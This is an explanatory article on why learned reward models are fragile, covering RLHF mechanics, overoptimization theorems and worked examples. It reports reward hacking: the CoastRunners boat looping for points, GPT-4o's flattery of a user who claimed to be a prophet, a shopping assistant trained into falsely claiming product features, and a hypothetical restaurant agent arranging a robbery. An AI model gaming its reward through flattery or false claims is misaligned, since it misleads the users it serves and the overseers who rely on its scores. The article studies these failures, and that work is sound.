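# Fragility of learned reward models: how small errors in a reward lead agents to degenerate solutions

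## How an agent is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts and receives a number, the reward, that rates what it did. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that highly rewarded actions become more frequent. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so developers train a second program, a reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Developers trained ChatGPT and most later chatbots this way. But a reward model only approximates people's wishes, and even quite small errors in its scores can lead an agent, after enough training, to behaviour that scores very well but is useless or harmful.

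An agent chooses what to do according to its policy, which gives a probability for every available action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete response, so the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses. The true reward is what the designers want, which they can rarely state as a formula. The agent therefore trains to raise a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as a reward model or a hand-written score.

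OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned a high proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. The reward was a hand-written score in CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Human players take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and trained an agent to raise it. The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Behaviour like this, which scores high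 on the proxy reward while failing at the intended task, is a degenerate solution. The score had looked safe because people who are trying to win the race hit targets on the way round, so in ordinary play points and progress rise together.

### Why rewards are learned at all

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. The following year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to use such feedback at scale. They give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks without a usable formula for the reward. The reward for either would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. People could demonstrate the task and let the agent copy them, but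 some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, such as moving a body with many joints and a non-human shape, even though anyone can recognise when it goes well.

Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate all of it. With a learned reward, people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

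### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step recipe for language models that became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first take a model trained to continue text and train it further on examples of questions with good answers, roughly 10,000 in that early recipe. The result is the base policy, the model before anyone optimizes it against a reward. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them; InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this. Finally, they optimize the policy against the reward model, which InstructGPT did with 31,000 prompts.

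To collect comparisons, developers sample two or more outputs from the policy and ask a person which is better. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

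The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Fitting that number to people's choices requires some assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the scores:

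P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person will choose A. Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's with a correction between four and five times as strong. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the recorded choices.

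Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and a high score means only "higher than the alternatives". Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. They also adjusted for human error. Under the plain formula, a very large gap in scores makes a mistaken choice almost impossible, but real people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate however obvious the answer is. So they assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. For the pair above, this lowers the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.79, and no gap can raise it above 0.95.

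### Optimizing the policy

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In the simplest version, the reward model stays frozen throughout, though Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of new behaviour while the agent trained.

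Left alone, this loop would move the policy wherever the scores are highest. Developers usually hold it back by charging the policy for its distance from the base policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which is the average, over responses y that the trained policy π produces, of how much more probable each response has become than it was under the base policy π₀, on a logarithmic scale:

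KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero when the two policies are identical and, as Lambert notes, it becomes large when the trained policy puts substantial probability on responses that the base policy almost never gave. In practice nobody sums over all possible responses. The training program samples responses from the current policy, looks up the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the difference. The quantity to maximize is then

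expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β is a positive number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started and a small one leaves it free to pursue reward. There is a reason for staying close beyond general caution. In the standard recipe the comparisons came from the base policy's own outputs, so the penalty, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, keeps the policy near the data on which the reward model trained.

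This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each response's probability under the base policy, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to one:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this in a few lines. Call the distribution on the right q. Substituting it into the objective turns "expected reward minus β times KL" into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals q. This exponential form, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, was familiar long before language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language-model researchers, who largely rediscovered it.

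Suppose the base policy gives a common response 90 percent of the time, with reward 1, and a rare response 10 percent of the time, with reward 3. Under the formula with β = 1, the rare response rises to 45 percent, at a KL divergence of 0.41. With β = 0.5, it rises to 86 percent, at a divergence of 1.58. The ratio between the two probabilities changes by a factor of exp(2/β), where 2 is the gap in reward, so halving β squares the factor. A response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training runs only approximate the formula's solution, since the algorithm adjusts a network with billions of parameters from a limited number of samples.

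Developers can also use a reward model without further training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This too moves the outputs away from the base distribution, by a distance that depends only on n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) put this distance, measured as KL divergence, at about 6 nats for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand. Training, search and choosing among samples all exert optimization pressure, meaning that they select, with varying strength, for outputs with high proxy reward.

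In 2026, developers use several kinds of scorer besides models that output a single number. Generative reward models are language models that give their assessment as text, with or without written reasoning first. Some use a list of written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains one on lists that mix items with a checkable value and items that call for a judgement of degree. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer often replaces the reward model. Many recipes combine these methods. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used automatic checks on reasoning problems and learned reward models for general requests. All of these scorers are still proxies, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check of only the final answer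 gives the same mark to sound reasoning and to a guess with invented reasoning attached.

### Where the errors come from

A reward model can be wrong because it was trained on too little data. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data improved all of them.

The judges are another source of error. Their preferences drift during labelling and depend on how a question is framed, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes. On complex material, their preferences can also be circular. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. When the three preferences are equally strong, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. Judges can also be consistently biased, which more data of the same kind will not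 correct. Lambert gives the example of preference data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones. Such data can reinforce flattery, for which an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious. When a user reported feeling like a god and a prophet, the model called it "incredibly powerful".

When an output is unlike anything in the comparison data, nothing ties its score to what people want. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that neural-network reward models in small simulated environments gave spuriously high rewards to some inputs unlike their training data. These errors matter because training raises the probability of whatever scores well, which moves the policy towards outputs whose scores are too high, whether or not the comparisons covered them.

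Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." In reinforcement learning, this failure is usually called reward hacking, which broadly means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that reduce, the true reward. Formal definitions are narrower and differ somewhat. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A proxy can meet this definition even if training would never lead an agent from the better policy to the worse one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome, as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

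*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as the stage of training in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. To observe it, researchers need a true reward they can measure, and asking people often enough is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large fixed reward model, the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, then scored the policies optimized against those proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell.

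Suppose the base policy in such a run has a true reward of 0. Training raises the true reward to 10, but it then falls to 6 while the proxy reward keeps rising. The decline after the peak is overoptimization, and the proxy is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define it, because it ranks the final policy above the one at the peak. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, reward hacking has not yet occurred, because the final policy's true reward is still higher than the base policy's.

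## Why an incomplete reward sacrifices what it leaves out

The boat in CoastRunners did not finish the race because its score did not count finishing. Learned rewards can have similar gaps, since the people who compare outputs overlook some things that matter and cannot see others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of an agent with such a reward and worked out when optimizing it leads to bad outcomes.

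The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. The true reward (utility, in the paper) rises whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources, and a state is feasible only if it stays within that supply. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The designers give the agent a proxy reward that counts some of the attributes and omits at least one. The agent then changes the state step by step, always keeping it feasible, until the proxy reward is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about the agent's route.

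Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that chooses what users of an online service see. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four quantities. Their squares may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

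Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the service starts with 2 on each counted attribute and 6 on each of the others, for a true reward of 16. The agent raises the two counted attributes together, first by using the spare budget and then by lowering diversity and well-being equally. The true reward climbs to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes reach 5. The proxy reward is only 10 at that point and can still grow, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Both rewards are then about 14.1, which leaves the true reward lower than at the start. In the paper's simulation, the true reward also rises, levels off and falls, and it ends lower than it started whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

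### Why the uncounted attributes fall to their minimum

The complete loss of diversity and well-being follows from a general theorem. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the agent has settled on a state in which diversity is above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly doesn't change the proxy reward, because the proxy leaves out diversity, but it frees up some of the budget. The agent can use this to increase revenue a little. The new state is within the budget and has a higher proxy reward, so the original state was not the maximum. The same argument applies to any state in which an attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum.

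The argument requires that the uncounted attribute use resources that a counted attribute could use instead. If diversity used no such resources, the agent would have no reason to reduce it. The proof does not involve the true reward, so, as Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the theorem also covers a proxy that counts something people do not value in itself and that is only correlated with what they do value. Targets and progress around the course rose together in ordinary play, but an agent that optimizes for targets will sacrifice progress wherever the two compete.

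*The Policy Cliff* (2025) derives a weaker result that does not require competition for resources. It splits the true reward into a part that the training reward includes and a part that it omits. Two actions may tie on the included part while one of them does better on the omitted part. Training does not favor the better action, and if the agent takes the other, its policy is optimal for the training reward but suboptimal for the true reward. The agent need not do worse than it did before training, though.

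### An example with two attributes

It is not always bad for an uncounted attribute to reach its minimum. Neth explores when it is with an example small enough to work by hand. There are two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The true reward is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each extra unit of an attribute doubles what that attribute costs. The best feasible state divides the budget equally, at x = y ≈ 3.32, with a true reward of 6.64. The proxy counts x alone, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty.

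The agent starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of budget. It first spends the spare budget on x and then gives up y one unit at a time, as the table shows.

| State (x, y) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

When the agent gives up the first unit of y, it adds 0.42 to x, and when it gives up the last, it adds less than 0.08. The proxy reward rises at every step, so the agent gives up even the last unit.

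From (2, 2) the same agent ends in the same place, but this time the true reward rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off. They would have been better off still if the agent had stopped at (4, 2), where the true reward was 6. This run therefore contains overoptimization, but someone who compared only the start with the end would miss it.

In other cases the proxy does no harm. If the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true reward is x + 2y and the proxy counts only y, the agent drives x to its minimum. This also maximizes the true reward, because each unit of budget adds twice as much to it when spent on y as when spent on x.

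### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Their condition concerns the set of states that fit within the budget and reach at least a chosen level of true reward, ignoring the lower bounds for the moment. This set must be compact for every choice of level. For points in ordinary space, compact means that the set does not stretch to infinity and that it includes its own edge. If the set is compact, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually breaks the budget or pushes the true reward below the chosen level.

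The example with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 meets the condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so a state with a total of at least zero cannot have either attribute below −4.32, and the collection is bounded. The example with the budget x + y ≤ 5 does not meet the condition, because one can swap a unit of x for a unit of y forever, staying within the budget while the true reward goes up.

If the condition holds, then for any omitted attribute and any level of true reward, there is a lower bound low enough that optimizing the proxy ends at or below that level. The converse is also true: if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this way, the condition holds. In the two-attribute example, the agent can gain only a limited amount of x, but its loss of y grows without limit as the lower bound of y falls. When that bound drops from 0 to −10, the agent gives up ten more units of y to gain less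 than 0.08 of x, and the true reward ends near −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, it ends near −95.7.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to interpret. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true reward gained by putting one more unit of resources into it. Compactness follows if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that true reward and resource use each add up across attributes and that each further unit always takes at least some fixed positive amount of resources. Sensitivity shrinks when each further unit benefits people less or takes more resources. Both are common, which suggests the condition is not unusual.

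Neth nevertheless thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and in a given case it may not be. The run from (2, 2) satisfies compactness but ends with a gain, since y cannot fall below zero. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every true reward that has a worst possible value. At that value all states qualify, including those with attributes arbitrarily far below zero, so the set is unbounded. As an example, Neth passes x + y through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps every number to between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The condition now fails, even though the best state is the same, the agent ends in the same corner, and people at (3, 3) still end up worse off.

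The complaint about bounded rewards seems less damaging to the theorem than to how people use it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the loss can grow without limit, which cannot happen if the reward has a worst possible value. But a developer usually wants to know whether the trained policy will be worse than the base policy, and compactness does not settle that.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

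Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible true reward, at least one uncounted attribute is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy drives all uncounted attributes to their minimum, so under this condition it cannot end in a best state. Neth defends the condition by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, with the proxy representing only some of them. A good settlement would be unlikely to leave every unrepresented party with nothing. The two-attribute example satisfies Minimal Balance from any start, because y is 3.32 in the best state. But optimizing the proxy can still increase true reward without reaching the best state, as it does in the run from (2, 2).

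Actual Balance requires that some uncounted attribute be above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Complete optimization must then leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. In the example, the best state with y = 0 has a true reward of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the true reward is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

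The size of the loss matters as well as its sign. Maximizing the proxy leaves the true reward 2.40 below its best feasible value from either start. Relative to its starting value, the true reward falls by 1.75 from (3, 3) and rises by 0.25 from (2, 2). Neth calls the shortfall from the best feasible value the ideal proxy loss, and the drop from the starting value the actual proxy loss. The ideal loss helps decide whether to use a proxy. If the effort of finding and maximizing the true reward would reduce the net result by more than 2.40, the crude proxy is the better choice.

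The objections to compactness don't apply to either condition, because both take the real lower bounds into account and depend only on how the states compare with each other, which the sigmoid doesn't change. However, Actual Balance assumes much of what one would like to prove. It includes the judgement that nothing the agent could gain would make up for losing the attribute entirely, and the theorem adds only that the agent will lose it. Someone who trains on a real reward model has to make that judgement for each quality the model might omit.

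### How well the conditions fit a reward model

For a reward model, the starting state is the base policy, and the attributes are qualities of the policy's responses, such as accuracy and clarity. Minimal Balance is plausible here because the best possible assistant is unlikely to be as bad as possible at everything the judges overlook.

Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how good the base policy already is. After training on examples of good answers, a language model usually gets a fair number of facts right, and a chatbot trained without regard for accuracy would probably be worse, however pleasant it was. A model that has only learned to continue text, and rarely answers the question, is closer to the starting point of (2, 2). In that case, losing one quality might be acceptable if the result is a usable assistant.

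Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how rewarding an assistant only for users' immediate satisfaction affects its accuracy. The assistant helped customers shop in a simulated marketplace. It had some or all of the information about each product, while customers could see only the price. The researchers examined what it said about the cheapest of three items, because customers are happiest to hear that this item has the feature they want. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share of responses claiming the item had it rose from 20.9 percent before training to 84.5 percent afterwards. When its information showed that the item lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

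Accuracy fell a long way in this experiment but did not reach its minimum. The association between the assistant's information and its claims dropped from 0.575 to 0.269 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). After training, the assistant still correctly reported a missing feature in about a quarter of cases, compared with 62 percent before. When Liang and colleagues questioned it separately about the same features, its answers suggested that it still had the information but had largely stopped passing it on. That fits the theory, in which the agent gives up an attribute because it adds nothing to the reward.

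A real policy stops short of the minimum partly because the theorem describes complete optimization, whereas real training ends earlier and usually includes a KL penalty. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer another reason. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which a worker with several tasks shifts effort towards the ones the employer can measure. In the AI version, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by aims it already shares with the designers. A quality that the evaluation leaves out keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight.

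Wang and Huang prove that an uncounted quality never gets more effort than it should. Whether it gets any depends on how much the first bit of effort achieves. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation gives the counted one the right weight. The ideal is then to split the effort equally. With λ = 0.5, the uncounted quality gets 20 percent of the effort, and the total value is about 5 percent below the ideal. With λ = 0.8, it gets 4 percent, and the total is 17 percent below. It gets no effort only when λ = 1. The loss is also smaller when effort spent on the counted quality improves the uncounted one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more coherent and more accurate.

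### A proxy that counts everything but weighs it wrongly

Reward models may rarely omit a quality entirely, because the model processes the whole response and its score could depend at least a little on every quality that the response shows. The problem is how the score combines these qualities. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score makes matters worse because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but the true reward is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would do no harm.

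Neth calls a proxy that omits attributes a "subset proxy", and notes that a proxy might instead include every attribute but combine them too simply. For instance, if the true reward is a weighted sum with unknown weights, designers might just add the attributes up. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses proxies of this kind under the name "tradeoff proxies". A tradeoff proxy goes up whenever any attribute that people care about goes up, but it may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

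An agent with such a proxy raises any attribute it can without lowering another, because doing so increases the proxy reward. It therefore ends on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which every gain in one attribute requires a loss in another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible states are bounded, then for every state on the frontier there is some tradeoff proxy whose optimization leads there. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy therefore guarantees only that the agent reaches the frontier, and the worst such proxy is exactly as bad as the worst state on it.

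The proof constructs the bad proxy, starting from the frontier state with the lowest true reward. Because this state lies on the frontier, no feasible state matches it on every attribute and beats it on one. With two attributes, a downward-sloping curve can therefore be drawn that passes through the chosen state and touches no other feasible state. Cross and colleagues show how to build a function that increases with both attributes and has this curve as a contour line. Within the budget, the function has its only maximum at the chosen state, so an agent that optimizes it hard enough ends there.

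Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant, buying the ingredients and cooking the meals. It has been trained to pursue two aims, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. With more expensive ingredients, it serves fewer but better meals. The frontier therefore runs from a few excellent meals to a very large number that satisfy nobody. Because the second extreme is also on the frontier, there is a proxy that rewards satisfaction but is highest when no customer is satisfied. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, Cross adds that a real restaurant would also have the problem of omitted attributes. An agent with only these two aims might raise money by arranging the robbery of a richer restaurant.

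In the two-attribute example with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the frontier is the curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and its worst points are the two ends. So the worst tradeoff proxy does exactly as much damage as leaving out y. To show how wrong the weights have to be to cause damage, the table gives the result of optimizing a weighted sum that gives x too much weight.

| Weight on x, with y at 1 | Final state (x, y) | True reward |
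|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 5 | (4.06, 1.74) | 5.80 |
| 10 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on x lowers the true reward by less than 3 percent, and y is eliminated only when the weight reaches 19. The error has to be this large because each further unit of x takes much more resources than the last, which makes it less worthwhile even under a proxy that overweights x.

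When attributes trade off at a constant rate, a small error in the reward weights can drive one of them to its minimum. Cross and colleagues use the example of a true reward of 2x + y and a proxy of x + 2y. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state is (5, 0), with a true reward of 10, but optimizing the proxy leads to (0, 5), with a true reward of 5. Under the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, optimizing the same proxy would reduce the true reward only from 10.2 to 9.2. To know how accurate the weights must be, a developer therefore also needs to know how easily the policy can exchange one attribute for another.

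Counting every attribute does offer some protection. In the example, no tradeoff proxy can lead to (0, 0), the worst feasible state, because both attributes could rise from there. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state only if no other state is better on every attribute or worse on every attribute. They consider such cases possible but not very natural.

The theorem also establishes only that a bad tradeoff proxy exists, not how likely it is, and training might hardly ever produce one. Estimating the probability requires knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Assuming that simpler functions are more likely doesn't settle this because, as Cross points out, simplicity depends on the formal language used to describe the functions, and the choice of language can make the probability arbitrarily large or small.

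### How soon the decline comes

These theorems all describe where optimization ends. When the true reward begins to fall matters more to someone deciding when to stop training, but little about this can be derived from the model. Neth notes that nothing follows about speed without further assumptions about the path the agent takes. In the worst case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the agent destroys a huge amount of an attribute that the incomplete reward leaves out for a tiny gain in one that it includes. The true reward then falls from the start, and the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

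Assuming that the agent wastes nothing gives a more useful answer. Such an agent reduces an uncounted attribute only to free resources for a counted one. The true reward then rises at first if the counted attributes have the highest sensitivities, meaning that resources do more good there than elsewhere. In the two-attribute example, the starting points (2, 4) and (4, 2) both use the whole budget and have a true reward of 6. From (2, 4), raising x while lowering y increases the true reward until both attributes equal 3.32, after which it declines. From (4, 2), every increase in x lowers the true reward. The proxy reward rises in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which case applies.

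A developer cannot locate the turning point in advance without knowing the sensitivities, which requires measuring the true reward, and the proxy was supposed to make that unnecessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to change the proxy as the sensitivities shift has the same problem. They also prove that the true reward would not decline if the agent could hold every uncounted attribute at its starting level. From (3, 3), such an agent would stop at (3.58, 3), with a true reward of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But it is hard to hold an attribute constant when nobody can measure it or has thought to list it. Time in the model also does not correspond to training steps or to KL divergence from the base policy, so a developer cannot calculate a stopping point from the theorems and has to find it by experiment.

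## Why behaviour is sensitive to small reward errors

A reward model can include everything people care about, weight it correctly, and still lead a policy to a degenerate solution if it badly overrates a few unusual outputs. Developers usually measure a reward model's average error on outputs like those in its training data, and a few bad scores barely change that average. Training the policy then moves it toward the highest-scoring outputs, and overrated outputs are especially common among these because overrating raises their scores.

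Suppose 100 responses each have a true reward of 0, and a scorer adds to each an independent random error from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores will average close to 0, but the highest will typically be about 2.5, all of it error. With 1,000 responses, the highest score will typically be about 3.2. Smith and Winkler named this bias the "optimizer's curse" in 2006 (*Valuing Winners*, 2026), and it is also known as the winner's curse.

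Better accuracy on past data doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines organisations that fit a model to past outcomes, use it to choose an action for each person, and then use such a model again to estimate the benefit. The paper simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still gave an estimated rise in employment of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22 to 75 percent. Some of those gains may be genuine, and the team behind one of the estimates has since developed a method that does not depend on a predictive model.

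The usual safeguard is to choose actions with one model and judge them with another fitted on separate data. This works if the errors are pure noise, since the two models' noise is unrelated, but it can fail if both models share a bias. Most models are built to avoid fitting noise, which pulls their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be small and stable on past data but large on the actions that the optimizer selects. They did not study language models, but a policy trained on a reward model also moves away from the data on which developers checked the scores.

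Overestimating an output's reward does harm only when it leads the agent to choose that output over a better one. If 100 responses are equally good, choosing the most overrated one does no harm.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a base policy can answer a prompt in three ways. It gives a good answer 50 percent of the time, for which the proxy reward and the true reward are both 1. It gives a poor answer 49.9 percent of the time, for which both rewards are 0. The remaining 0.1 percent of responses are an exploit with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1. The table applies the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty β, which decreases down the table.

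| Policy | KL divergence | Good | Poor | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.13 | 72% | 27% | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.61 | 80% | 11% | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| β = 1/3 | 2.60 | 54% | 2.7% | 43% | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.2 | 6.66 | 2.2% | under 0.1% | 98% | 2.96 | −0.96 |

This reward model looks excellent on the base policy's own responses, where its average error is 0.004, but its average error is 3.9 on the responses of the policy trained with β = 0.2. On the base policy's responses, it also ranks two responses of different kinds correctly 99.6 percent of the time. A developer who sampled 1,000 of these responses to check the scores would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no exploit.

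The true reward peaks at about 0.76 when β is near 0.65, and most of its collapse happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The collapse is abrupt because the ratio of exploits to good answers, 0.002 × exp(2/β), grows quickly as β shrinks. It rises from one exploit for every nine good answers at β = 0.5 to 44 exploits for every good answer at β = 0.2. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) also treats training on human feedback as an exponential reweighting of this kind, and finds that it can amplify errors in the learned reward.

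Making an exploit rarer gives only limited protection, because its base probability enters the comparison through its logarithm. Exploits overtake good answers when β falls to 0.32. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one response in a million, this would happen at about β = 0.15, roughly half the original value.

The size of the error matters less than whether it puts the exploit above the best genuine answer. If the exploit's proxy reward were 0.9, the reward model would still overrate it by 1.9, but as β approached zero the policy would settle on the good answer and the true reward would rise to 1. If the proxy reward were 1.1, the policy would settle on the exploit and the true reward would fall to −1. The average error on the base policy's responses is about 0.002 in both cases. Nobody trains to that limit, though, and at β = 0.2 the policy would use an exploit with a score of 1.1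 only 0.3 percent of the time, so an exploit that scores only slightly above the best genuine answer does damage only when the penalty is very weak.

The result also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 3 gives the exploit no more advantage than a score of 1.1. With eight samples, the true reward is 0.98. The β = 0.5 row of the table has about the same KL divergence, but its true reward is only 0.72. With 1,000 samples, at least one is an exploit 63 percent of the time, and the true reward falls to −0.26.

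### How few errors are enough

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of such failures, warned that a learned reward over many dimensions might be vulnerable if it had pathologically high values along even one of them. In addition to their result on tradeoff proxies with wrong weights, Cross and colleagues asked how accurate any proxy must be before it is safe to optimize without limit. They call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimization takes the true reward to its lowest possible value, for any optimization method and any starting distribution that gives every state some chance of occurring.

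The simplest model has a finite number of states. The true reward and the proxy reward both lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best outcome imaginable, and training guarantees that they agree on all but a certain share of the states. If no state has a true reward of 1, one error is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy. The proof sets the proxy reward of the worst state to 1 and keeps it equal to the true reward in every other state.

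In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The best outcome is for both trains to go straight, because turning delays them and they crash if both turn.

| Trains that turn | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

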